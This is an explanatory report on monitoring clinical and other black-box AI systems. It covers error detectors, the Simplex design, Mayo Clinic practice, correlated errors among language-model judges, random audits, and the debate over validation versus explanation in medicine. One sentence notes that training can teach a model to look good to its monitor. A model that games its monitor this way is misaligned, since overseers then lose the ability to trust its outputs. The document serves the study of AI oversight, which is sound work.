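"Similar" confidence means the detector is about as reliable as usual. When confidence is decreased, the suggested action is to ignore the detector and read the scan normally. Fang and colleagues set these thresholds with advice from radiologists, based on how accurate the detector was at each level of agreement. They seem to have used the same scans to set the thresholds and evaluate the monitor, which would make the results look somewhat too good.

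The detector was right on 1,479 of 1,617 scans (91%) when all five networks agreed with it, compared with 848 of 1,302 (65%) when at least one disagreed. The networks usually agreed about large bleeds and clearly normal brains, but disagreed about very small bleeds and about calcium deposits or tumours that look like blood. On the 138 scans that all six models got wrong, the monitor gave its highest confidence grade. The next section examines this failure.

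About 45% of the test scans showed a bleed, far more than most departments see. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled the scans to imitate settings in which 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. They assumed that a radiologist who reviews a flagged scan always reads it correctly, and counted a false alarm whenever the monitor flagged a correct result.

Their two main figures are hard to compare because the gain in accuracy is relative to the detector's accuracy on positive or negative results alone, while the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. The last column of this table therefore converts the gains into shares of all scans, using the detector's sensitivity (60%) and specificity (96%), which can be calculated from the published counts.

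| Detector's result | Patients with a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms | Errors corrected, share of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 0.84% |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 0.98% |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 0.37% |

The monitor is most useful for checking positive results when bleeds are rare. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of the detector's positive results are correct, and reviewing the flagged ones raises that share to about 63%. Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about positive results are worthwhile at every prevalence. The converted figures support this at 15% and 5%, but at 30% the monitor raises about one false alarm for every error it helps to correct.

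Fang and colleagues found that monitoring negative results had a net benefit only at 30% prevalence. At 15%, the gain and the false alarms roughly cancel out. At 5%, the detector's negative results are already 98% accurate, and the monitor raises nearly four false alarms for every missed bleed it catches. Some hospitals might accept that ratio, because a missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm means a second look at a scan. Others might find that radiologists start to ignore the warnings.

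The benefits also depend on whether the radiologist would catch a bleed the detector missed without any warning. The study compares the monitored detector with the detector alone, but in practice a radiologist also reads the scan.

Setting up such a monitor takes a lot of labelled data. Performance improved with more training scans, although the gains levelled off before the full 18,370. Four or five networks were generally enough. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans did best, possibly because large ones had adapted too closely to a training set in which 41% did. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. It recommends that policymakers consider making vendors provide for monitoring as a condition of deployment, since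 many hospitals could not build this themselves.

### The Simplex design

The five Stanford networks supply evidence that an output is right, but they can't guarantee it. A control engineering design called Simplex can guarantee safety for some tasks, even when nobody understands the main controller. It combines a complex, unverified controller that performs well, a simple, verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

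*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a very fast sorting program that might contain errors, and a slow one that is provably correct. The system runs the fast program but lets it only rearrange items, not add, change or delete them. It then checks that each item in the output is in the right order relative to the next. For a million items this takes 999,999 comparisons, while a simple method such as bubble sort can need about 500 billion to sort them. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the original items, so the final output is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

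A vehicle is harder to protect, because by the time it breaks a safety limit it may be too late to act. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but it certainly will. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit now, and *recoverable* if the backup controller can keep the system within the limits from then on. A car that can brake at a rate *a* and is at distance *d* from the wall is recoverable if its speed is at most

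v = √(2ad).

With *a* = 8 metres per second squared and *d* = 50 metres, the limit is about 28 metres per second, or 100 km/h. The monitor has to switch a little before that limit. If it checks ten times a second, a car at that speed travels almost three metres between checks.

The guarantee follows from a short argument:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the monitor works out where it would lead. If the new state is recoverable, the command goes through.
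3. If it is not, the backup takes over. The current state is recoverable, so the backup can keep the system safe.
4. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable states, whatever the complex controller does.

The complex controller could be a neural network or a person, because this argument relies only on the check in the second step and the backup in the third. Both must therefore be simple enough to verify. If checking safety were as hard as doing the task, the monitor would be as hard to verify as the controller and would need a monitor of its own, a problem Hobbs and colleagues put as "who checks the checker?" Simplex therefore works only if the safety property is simpler to check than the task is to perform, a safe fallback exists, and the monitor can complete the check in time with the information it has.

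Hobbs and colleagues advise against the Simplex design when a simple controller could do the whole job. Rudin takes much the same view of prediction, that nobody needs a black box if a readable model is good enough. Simplex is for tasks where the simple controller is safe but performs too poorly to use all the time.

Engineers have since applied the design to machine learning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses it with deep-learning controllers and notes that each new application needs its own switching rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same switch to a verified controller in physical systems that rely on large pretrained models.

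### An aircraft, a diagnosis and a loan

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of the design, with the pilot as the complex controller.

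Auto GCAS meets the condition well. It repeatedly predicts the path of a pull-up from the aircraft's current position and compares it with a map of the terrain. This check is far simpler than flying a combat mission. The fallback is a single manoeuvre that every pilot knows. To keep the system from interfering often, the designers made it activate only when about a second and a half or less remains before a pull-up would be too late, and never during landings. But the guarantee covers only the model of the aircraft and terrain that the engineers verified. Test pilots knew the system as 98% reliable.

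A diagnosis from a brain scan fails the condition, because checking that it is right means looking for a bleed, which is the task itself. The Stanford monitor therefore needs five networks as complicated as a detector. A radiologist can read the scan as a fallback, but nobody has verified the radiologist either. A simple program can check that the scan shows a head and that the slices have the right thickness, but a scan can pass both checks and still get the wrong diagnosis.

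This design suits some medical treatments much better. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but a simple device can count the doses and block any beyond a safe limit. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies the design to a neural network that controls an artificial pancreas. This version also retrains the network after an unsafe command and can later return control to it. In both cases there is a physical quantity to limit, the morphine dose or the blood sugar level, but a diagnosis has no equivalent quantity.

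Monitoring a loan model fails for a different reason. No check can establish on the day of the decision whether the applicant will repay. The lender finds out years later, or never if it refuses the loan. What to do instead of relying on the model is also disputed. Refusing the loan protects the lender from default but harms an applicant who would have repaid, and a loan officer may be no more accurate than the model. A lender can still enforce simple limits, such as a maximum loan for a given income, which cap its loss on a bad prediction but don't make the prediction more accurate.

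In diagnosis and credit decisions, a monitor can raise or lower confidence in a black-box model, but it cannot make the model safe the way Auto GCAS protects an aircraft.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model also switches between a simple part and a complex one, but here the simple part takes the easy cases and a black box takes the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* gives an example trained to predict reoffending on the COMPAS data:

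1. If the person is 30 or over and has no prior crimes, predict no.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 24 to 30 and has more than five prior crimes, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person is 30 or over and has one to three prior crimes, predict no.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

The rules serve as the gate, so in this example nobody under 24 gets a readable decision.

The study trained such models with four methods on three datasets about reoffending, income and employment. It measured the share of each demographic group that the readable part covered, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. In several cases the difference approached 100 percentage points, meaning the readable part covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. Differences tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people overall. With one method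 on the COMPAS data, the rules generally covered black defendants less often than other groups. One likely reason is that black defendants in these data tend to be younger and have more prior offences, while rules like those above mostly cover older people with few prior offences.

Chance also affects who gets the readable part of the model. The researchers retrained each model 1,000 times on resampled data and kept the versions with nearly the same accuracy. When both parts of the model handled many cases, these versions often differed in which people they assigned to the readable part. A defendant could therefore be denied a readable decision because of an arbitrary choice between similarly accurate models.

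The researchers changed two of the training methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed by more than five percentage points between groups. This greatly reduced the group differences on new cases and barely affected accuracy, but it did not make the treatment of individuals any less arbitrary. The black box also still decides some people's cases, so a lender that must give reasons for every refusal would need an explanation method for the applicants its rules do not cover.

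### Monitoring at Mayo Clinic

Most research on monitors uses past cases, so reports from hospitals that run monitors every day are valuable. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it built. Twelve of them outline structures such as kidneys or arteries, and five process images in other ways. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week.

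Mayo has full access to these algorithms, but many of the problems it describes showed up in simple counts. Staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures each day and review usage, failures and drift each week. Two algorithms' weekly runs fell to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the text label that the software used to select them. Support staff ran it by hand until the team updated the selection rules. The other, which outlines the prostate, had stopped receiving scans after a change to the computer systems. Mayo retired it because a similar model was already in use elsewhere. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

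An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024, but the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%, and each failure seemed like an isolated case to the staff who investigated it. At the annual review, the team compared all the failures and found that many involved images from a new type of CT scanner. The algorithm could not process very large images with very thin slices, which this scanner often produced.

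The team's first remedy was a simple monitor that now withholds from the algorithm any scan with images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. Specialists outline the arteries in these scans by hand, which takes a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 when they can start from the algorithm's outline. But the algorithm often ran for over an hour on large images before it failed, so withholding them saved time. Meanwhile, the team began to develop a new model for the new scanners.

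Monitoring also caught a human error. Approvals of one algorithm's results rose suddenly because a new user who wanted another algorithm's results was approving both. Approved results can enter the patient's record, so the team clarified its training materials.

In all these cases, something was visibly missing or unusual. The software cannot distinguish a misplaced outline from a normal output, so Mayo relies on people to notice and report it. For three algorithms, specialists correct the outlines and the system saves their corrections, which gives the team a direct measure of error. Cook and colleagues do not report how many wrong outlines the specialists caught or missed.

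## How monitors fail

A monitor can fail by flagging a correct output or by raising no alarm when the primary model is wrong. The second failure is called a *joint miss*. Changing the monitor's threshold usually makes one of these failures less common and the other more common.

### False alarms

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a detector that gets 2% of them wrong. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90% of the detector's errors and 5% of its correct results.

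| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) flag actual errors, because the model is rarely wrong. That share falls as the model gets more accurate. If the model were wrong in 0.5% of cases, only about 8% of the alarms would be real.

Commercial products can also raise many false alarms when the condition they detect is rare. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three haemorrhage detectors on 3,902 past head scans from a Stockholm hospital, where 4.5% of patients had a bleed. When the detectors reported a bleed, they were right 51%, 54% and 80% of the time.

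People who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Radiologists and researchers often raise this worry, but none of the studies cited here measured how often radiologists dismiss a correct alarm. Fang and colleagues warn that loose thresholds undermine trust in their haemorrhage monitor. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, and one objected that clicking a button on every case defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save work. Järlevi and colleagues calculated how many more bleeds a radiologist would find with a detector's help, but assumed that the radiologist accepts every correct flag and rejects every false one. They acknowledge that this leaves out alert fatigue, among other things, and expect somewhat worse results in practice.

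A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also loses real ones. The haemorrhage monitor flags a "no bleed" result only when all five networks disagree with the detector, and the accuracy gains that Fang and colleagues report imply that it flagged only about one in five of the bleeds the detector missed. It flagged about a third of the detector's false reports of a bleed.

A vendor can also remove a common cause of false alarms. For one of the Stockholm detectors, 85 of 110 false findings lay on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on a nearby venous channel. Retraining could probably prevent many of these. But real bleeds also occur along the falx, so the vendor would have to check that the new version still finds them.

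### Joint misses

Suppose a primary model and its monitor each miss a proportion *p* of cases, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. The definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events gives

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

A hospital's primary model and its monitor might each miss 10% of cases. If their misses are independent, they miss 1% of cases together, and the monitor misses 10% of the cases the model misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, shared errors raise these figures to 5.5% and 55%, so the monitor misses more than half of the cases in which the hospital needs it. Testing the monitor alone won't reveal this, because the correlation depends on how both perform on the same cases.

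The haemorrhage study ran a detector and a monitor made of five other networks on the same scans. The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and all five networks agreed with it on 138 of them (23%). If each network had been wrong on 40% of the 592 scans, independently of the others, all five would have been wrong together on about six. In 117 of the 138 cases, the patient had a bleed that all six models missed. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. For those patients, the monitor could be worse than no monitor, because it might lead a radiologist to look less carefully.

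They suggest training the networks on artificial scans with faint bleeds and convincing lookalikes. This would help only with difficulties that someone thinks to simulate. Outsiders also can't tell whether the detector and the networks learned from the same scans.

People share errors with models too, though often fewer. In Stockholm, the first radiologist to read each scan missed 24 of the 176 known bleeds, and the best detector, made by Aidoc, missed 17. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about two of the same bleeds, but they shared seven, a correlation of about 0.26. Aidoc's detector still found the other 17 bleeds that the radiologist missed, which supports Järlevi and colleagues' view that people and software complement each other. But another detector found only 3 of the radiologist's 24 missed bleeds, although its overall sensitivity of 64% would have led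 a hospital to expect about 15.

### How far models' errors correlate

Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. Developers often use one language model to check another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. When one model graded another, it marked their shared mistakes as correct and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

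Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. To summarise the overlap, Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth,

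n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. However many models join, the result can't exceed 1/r.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to 21 model set-ups that check product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies it to models that choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Independent votes |
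|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 set-ups (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three models in the third row come from different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. At an error rate of 8%, the formula for joint misses predicts that two of them would be wrong together 7.4 times as often as if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured 7.7 times.

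Hard questions, which any model is more likely to get wrong, explain little of the overlap. When Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty explained only 7–14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

Counting votes differently doesn't recover much either, since the best established methods closed at most 11% of that gap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat each of its members.

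A monitor could instead flag every disagreement among models, which would catch far more errors than a vote corrects. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of those. The monitor would therefore send the other 681 questions to a person, most of them needlessly, and still miss the 29 errors.

The more promising remedy is a monitor that makes different mistakes from the primary model. *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. If the primary model and the monitor each miss 10% of cases, using a monitor from a different family reduces the share that both miss from 5.8% to 4.1%, still about four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

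Larger differences between models can help more, but the models that differ most may also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open ones, but the small ones were wrong about a third of the time. A majority vote of the mixed panel of eleven models was more accurate than a vote of the three frontier models alone on one dataset (71.3% versus 68.0%) and less accurate on another (91.5% versus 93.3%). A buyer therefore can't choose a monitor by its maker or size, and has to measure shared errors on trusted cases from the intended use.

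These correlations come from language tasks, so they may differ for medical scans or loan decisions. But the 138 haemorrhage scans suggest that the problem also occurs outside language tasks.

### Errors learned from the same data

Models can share an error because they learned it from the same source. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* includes a question about the smallest human chromosome. Every model that got it wrong answered 22, although chromosome 21 is smaller. The study attributes such errors to associations the models share, such as an outdated fact. Two or more models failed on only five questions, but on each one the failing models gave the same wrong answer.

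A monitor would probably also fail on the pneumonia records, in which aggressive treatment made asthma look protective. Nobody tested this; it is an inference from how the models learn. A monitor trained on the same records would learn the same false association, so when the primary model rated an asthma patient as low risk, the monitor would do the same and raise no alarm. Adding networks of other designs wouldn't help, and more records from the same hospitals would only make all the models more confident.

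Most other monitoring signals would also miss the error. Asthma patients are not unusual enough to trigger a distance check, and the model's stated uncertainty is based on the same misleading death data. Drift statistics would not change, because the pattern was there from the start. Even a test on held-out patients would count the low risk predictions as correct. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would catch the error, but someone would have to suspect a problem with asthma before writing it.

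Checking whether models agree compares models built from the same records. A doctor who reads the asthma term compares it with knowledge from outside the records, so they can catch an error that every model shares. The doctor doesn't strictly need to see inside the primary model, because a faithful curve drawn from a black box by an explanation method might also show asthma lowering the predicted risk. With either approach, a doctor who believes that asthma lowers the risk, or who has no view, will miss the error.

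Training can also produce shared blind spots by teaching a model to look good to its monitor. This happens mainly with frontier models.

### Drift in the model, the monitor and the doctors

Fang and colleagues propose tracking how often their monitoring networks agree with the detector, since a lasting change in agreement could point to new scanners, different patients or altered procedures. This works only if the new conditions affect the networks and the detector differently. When a hospital replaces a CT scanner, both start receiving the new images on the same day. If those images made small bleeds harder to see, the detector and the networks might all miss more of them and agree as often as before. The study did not test such a change.

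A check on the images themselves, such as the distance measure that Luis and colleagues used on chest X-rays, doesn't depend on either model's answers. It can detect that the images have changed, but finding out whether the results have become worse requires correct diagnoses from after the change.

Hospitals usually take those diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Comparing the AI's results with the reports was the most common way of checking it among the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed. But the reports can drift too if radiologists begin to defer to the AI. Their reports will then match its results more often, and its measured accuracy will rise even if it is getting worse.

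The rising agreement that Luis and colleagues saw at one hospital trust could be an early sign of this, but the evidence is weak. Of the four doctors there, one agreed with the tools increasingly often, another less often, and none crossed the threshold the researchers had set for a real change. A hospital can keep an independent standard for judging the AI by having radiologists report some scans before they see its answer, but those patients lose whatever benefit the AI gives to a first reading.

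### Thresholds from another setting

The monitor in the first table would do well in a clinic where the detector is wrong in 10% of cases, since 67% of the monitor's alarms would flag actual errors. If the hospital used the same monitor and threshold in a department where the detector is wrong in 2% of cases, only 27% of the alarms would flag actual errors.

Prevalence can differ even within a single hospital. At Fang and colleagues' institution, 35% of inpatient head scans in the second half of 2024 showed a bleed, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans. Warnings about "no bleed" results were useful only at the highest prevalence they tested, so a hospital that tuned the monitor on inpatients and then used it everywhere would give its emergency radiologists mostly false alarms.

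The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each department, which requires labelled errors from each. Where 2% of "no bleed" results are wrong, staff would have to reread about 2,500 of them to find 50 errors. A new threshold also can't fix networks that are fitted too closely to the prevalence in their training set.

### Alarms without a fallback

An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it. At ten minutes each, the 670 alarms in the first table would take a radiologist 112 hours. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Flagging a doubtful X-ray does little for the patient if it goes to the back of that queue, and moving it to the front delays someone else.

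A hospital could set the threshold to produce only as many alarms as its staff can handle, but then which errors go unexamined would depend on staffing rather than risk. Nash and colleagues consider freeing staff by letting AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which British rules currently forbid. In the studies they cite, tools set to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays cleared only 28–67% of the normal ones, so radiologists would still have to read the rest. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become worse at recognising one, which would make them a weaker fallback as the hospital came to depend on them.

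Alarms about a tool as a whole can also go unaddressed. Doctors have an established way to report a drug's side effects, but Chow and colleagues found no clear definition of an "AI adverse event" and no clear procedure for escalating one.

### Who checks the monitor?

A hospital could buy a second monitor to check the first, but then it would need to know whether the second one works. One radiologist in the interviews made this objection, saying "you have two variables" when software extracts diagnoses from written reports to check an AI.

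Random audits end the regress, because they compare outputs with the right answer instead of with another model. The hospital picks cases at random, and experts work out the correct diagnosis without seeing what the model or the monitor concluded. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model's error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if experts review about 300 such cases and find no errors, a hospital can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

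To look for joint misses, the hospital should draw the sample from cases that raised no alarm. Nash and colleagues suggest a similar check for AI that reports X-rays without a human reader, in which radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. Without such a check, removing the human reader would also remove the usual way of discovering errors, which is to compare the reader's report with a later one.

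In the Stockholm study, both radiologists and all three detectors called 3,517 scans clear. Nobody reviewed those scans again, so any bleeds they all missed went uncounted. Järlevi and colleagues think few important bleeds were missed, but recommend that an expert panel check in a future study. Even if experts had reread 300 of the scans and found nothing, there could still have been as many as 35 missed bleeds among the 3,517, compared with the 176 known bleeds.

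An audit of 300 scans that finds no errors is also weak evidence that the detector and monitor catch bleeds, because at a prevalence of 5% only about 15 of the patients would have one. To show that the two together miss fewer than 1% of bleeds, the hospital would need a sample of about 300 bleeds, which would take about 6,000 scans. The result applies only while patients and equipment stay the same, and each subgroup needs its own sample.

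Auditors also make mistakes. The second radiologist in Stockholm missed 8 of the 176 known bleeds, so an audit works best when it can use later scans or the patient's progress. A lender faces a harder problem, because it cannot learn whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay unless it lends to some of them.

Hospitals seldom audit their AI. Ten of the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were not monitoring theirs, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. All 16 had experience with AI or an interest in it, so typical departments may well have monitored theirs less.

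Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist had done the monitoring without pay or time set aside during working hours. Another had received no advice on monitoring from the vendor, and others described slow negotiations over which patient data they could share. Some departments let users report errors by clicking a button, but people tend to click only when the AI is wrong, so the reports can reveal a fault but can't be used to calculate an error rate.

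At five minutes each, rereading 300 scans would take 25 hours. That is little time for a hospital but a lot for a volunteer, and several of the radiologists wanted monitoring to be part of somebody's paid job.

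## Medicine and the question of whether tested reliability is enough

A hospital can learn how often its AI is wrong by auditing it carefully, without learning how it works. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether knowing the error rate is enough to justify using the AI on patients. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two positions. On the "Validation View", a doctor may rely on a black box that has passed the tests medicine sets for drugs and devices. On the "Explanation View", the doctor also needs to know why the model gave this output for this patient.

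### The comparison with drugs

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for validation in 2019. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes it as an argument for consistency: medicine should hold models to the standard it already applies to other treatments. It has five steps:

1. Doctors are justified in giving a treatment that works in careful trials, even if nobody knows why it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain.
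2. A trial is better evidence than an explanation, because medical theories are often wrong.
3. An opaque model resembles such a treatment. It produces useful results without a theory of why they are right.
4. So doctors are justified in using an opaque model for a particular task if careful tests show that it does that task well.
5. A less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. Anyone who prefers it because it is readable must show a benefit that outweighs the harm.

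Medical history offers plenty of evidence for the second step. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because theory said this would keep the cancer from returning, and only a series of trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of the people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died. London worries that a readable model could lead to the same mistake, since a doctor who finds its reasons plausible may use it for a purpose nobody has tested.

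The third step also compares the model with the doctor. Doctors routinely adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that go beyond the trial evidence. As with the model, nobody can inspect the pattern-matching behind those judgements.

London responds to the case of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective by arguing that a model should be used only for the task it has passed tests for, whether or not anyone can read it. This model could predict deaths under the usual care, but not who needed that care. London's account of the error is fair, but it assumes that somebody notices the two tasks are different. The researchers in the 1990s noticed because they saw the problem in another team's readable rule. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk might also have revealed the problem, but only after patients had died.

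### What counts as reliable

"Careful tests" needs a definition. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer one under the name *computational reliabilism*. A doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, and four indicators show whether it does:

- developers have checked the model against known solutions and real data;
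- its results survive changes in how it was built, so they are not an accident of the design;
- there is a record of where it has succeeded and failed in use;
- experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain the first only moves the problem, because the doctor has no more insight into the second than into the first. This is a good objection to explaining a black box with another program, but it does not apply to a short scoring system, which has no second program.

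Grote finds the four indicators sensible but too vague to use, because nobody has said how much checking is enough or how accurate a medical model must be. The formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that got lucky, so a model slightly better than a bad predecessor could pass. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that Durán and Jongsma contradict themselves by saying in one place that reliability does not require transparency and in another that it does.

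Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable output tells a doctor what to do. Suppose a model detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the model and put safety first. Explaining the prediction would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how much risk to accept from infection and from treatment.

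### Testing instead of explaining

Two papers from 2021 arrived at the Validation View by criticising explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care. Holm reports that they want developers to test models on as many different populations as possible, and to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disadvantaged. They also describe an "interpretability gap" in heat maps. A doctor who sees a shadow in the highlighted part of a lung will tend to assume that the model responded to the same shadow, but the map does not show this.

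Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, say that explanations of black-box models give "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having understood the model. They note that changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and that a rule requiring explanations would push developers towards models that are easy to approximate. They would prefer regulators to require clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. The FDA had cleared most medical AI by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a product already on the market, usually with no trial.

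Neither paper opposes interpretable models, and Babic and colleagues say when medicine needs one. For software that classifies heart rhythms, they would take the most accurate model available. But if a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model's prediction of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy. The patients are then competing for something scarce, and fairness requires a procedure that everyone can examine beforehand.

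### Where a model differs from a drug

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way every year, but a model may change as it receives new data, and the world it learned from changes too. They imagine a model that learns to rate cancers as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. The model is reliable until the factory closes, but after that its ratings may lead to unnecessary surgery for people from that postcode. This overtreatment is hard to spot because removing a harmless tumour looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it.

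A model's reliability depends on where it is used as much as on when. Grote argues that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to the clinic if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

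London's argument can accommodate this if each hospital tests the model again, and London does ask for continued audits. But the argument then requires much more testing. No hospital can repeat a large trial for every scanner and software update, and even a modest audit for joint misses can take thousands of scans.

Trials of any kind are also scarce. Genin and Grote, in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), observe that most studies use past cases outside the clinic and measure proxies for the outcomes that matter to patients. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024), found 86 randomised trials. The main result was positive in 81% of them, but it usually concerned diagnostic performance, and most trials took place at a single centre. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, in *A normative framework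 for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023), cite reviews in which two fifths of the tools that reached a trial did no better than standard care. For most products, then, the condition in London's fourth step is not met. This is a problem with practice rather than with the argument, but a hospital misreads the argument if it cites it to justify an untested product.

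London co-wrote that 2023 paper, which broadens what a trial should test. Just as a drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, a model helps only as part of an "intervention ensemble" that includes the staff, the thresholds and the actions that follow an output. One hospital's sepsis warning system, Sepsis Watch, worked largely because nurses pressed the care teams to respond to it. IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, had to exceed set levels of sensitivity and specificity in a large study before approval, but the study did not measure whether patients were better off afterwards.

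### Facts the model never saw

A doctor usually has information about a patient that the model does not. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose chest X-ray is normal. The AI may correctly classify the X-ray as normal, but the patient may still need a CT scan.

A doctor who combines a model's output with other facts needs to know which facts the output already reflects. If a risk score includes smoking, a doctor who raises the risk because the patient smokes counts smoking twice. A vendor could supply a list of the model's inputs without explaining how the model works. The list would largely prevent this double counting, but it would not show how much weight the model gave smoking.

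Grote worries that validation alone leaves the doctor with little to do except defer. Holm develops this worry with a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better for her than a smaller operation, but her doctor can say only that the system is usually right. Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a well-tested model, but thinks that decisions a doctor shares with a patient also require an explanation.

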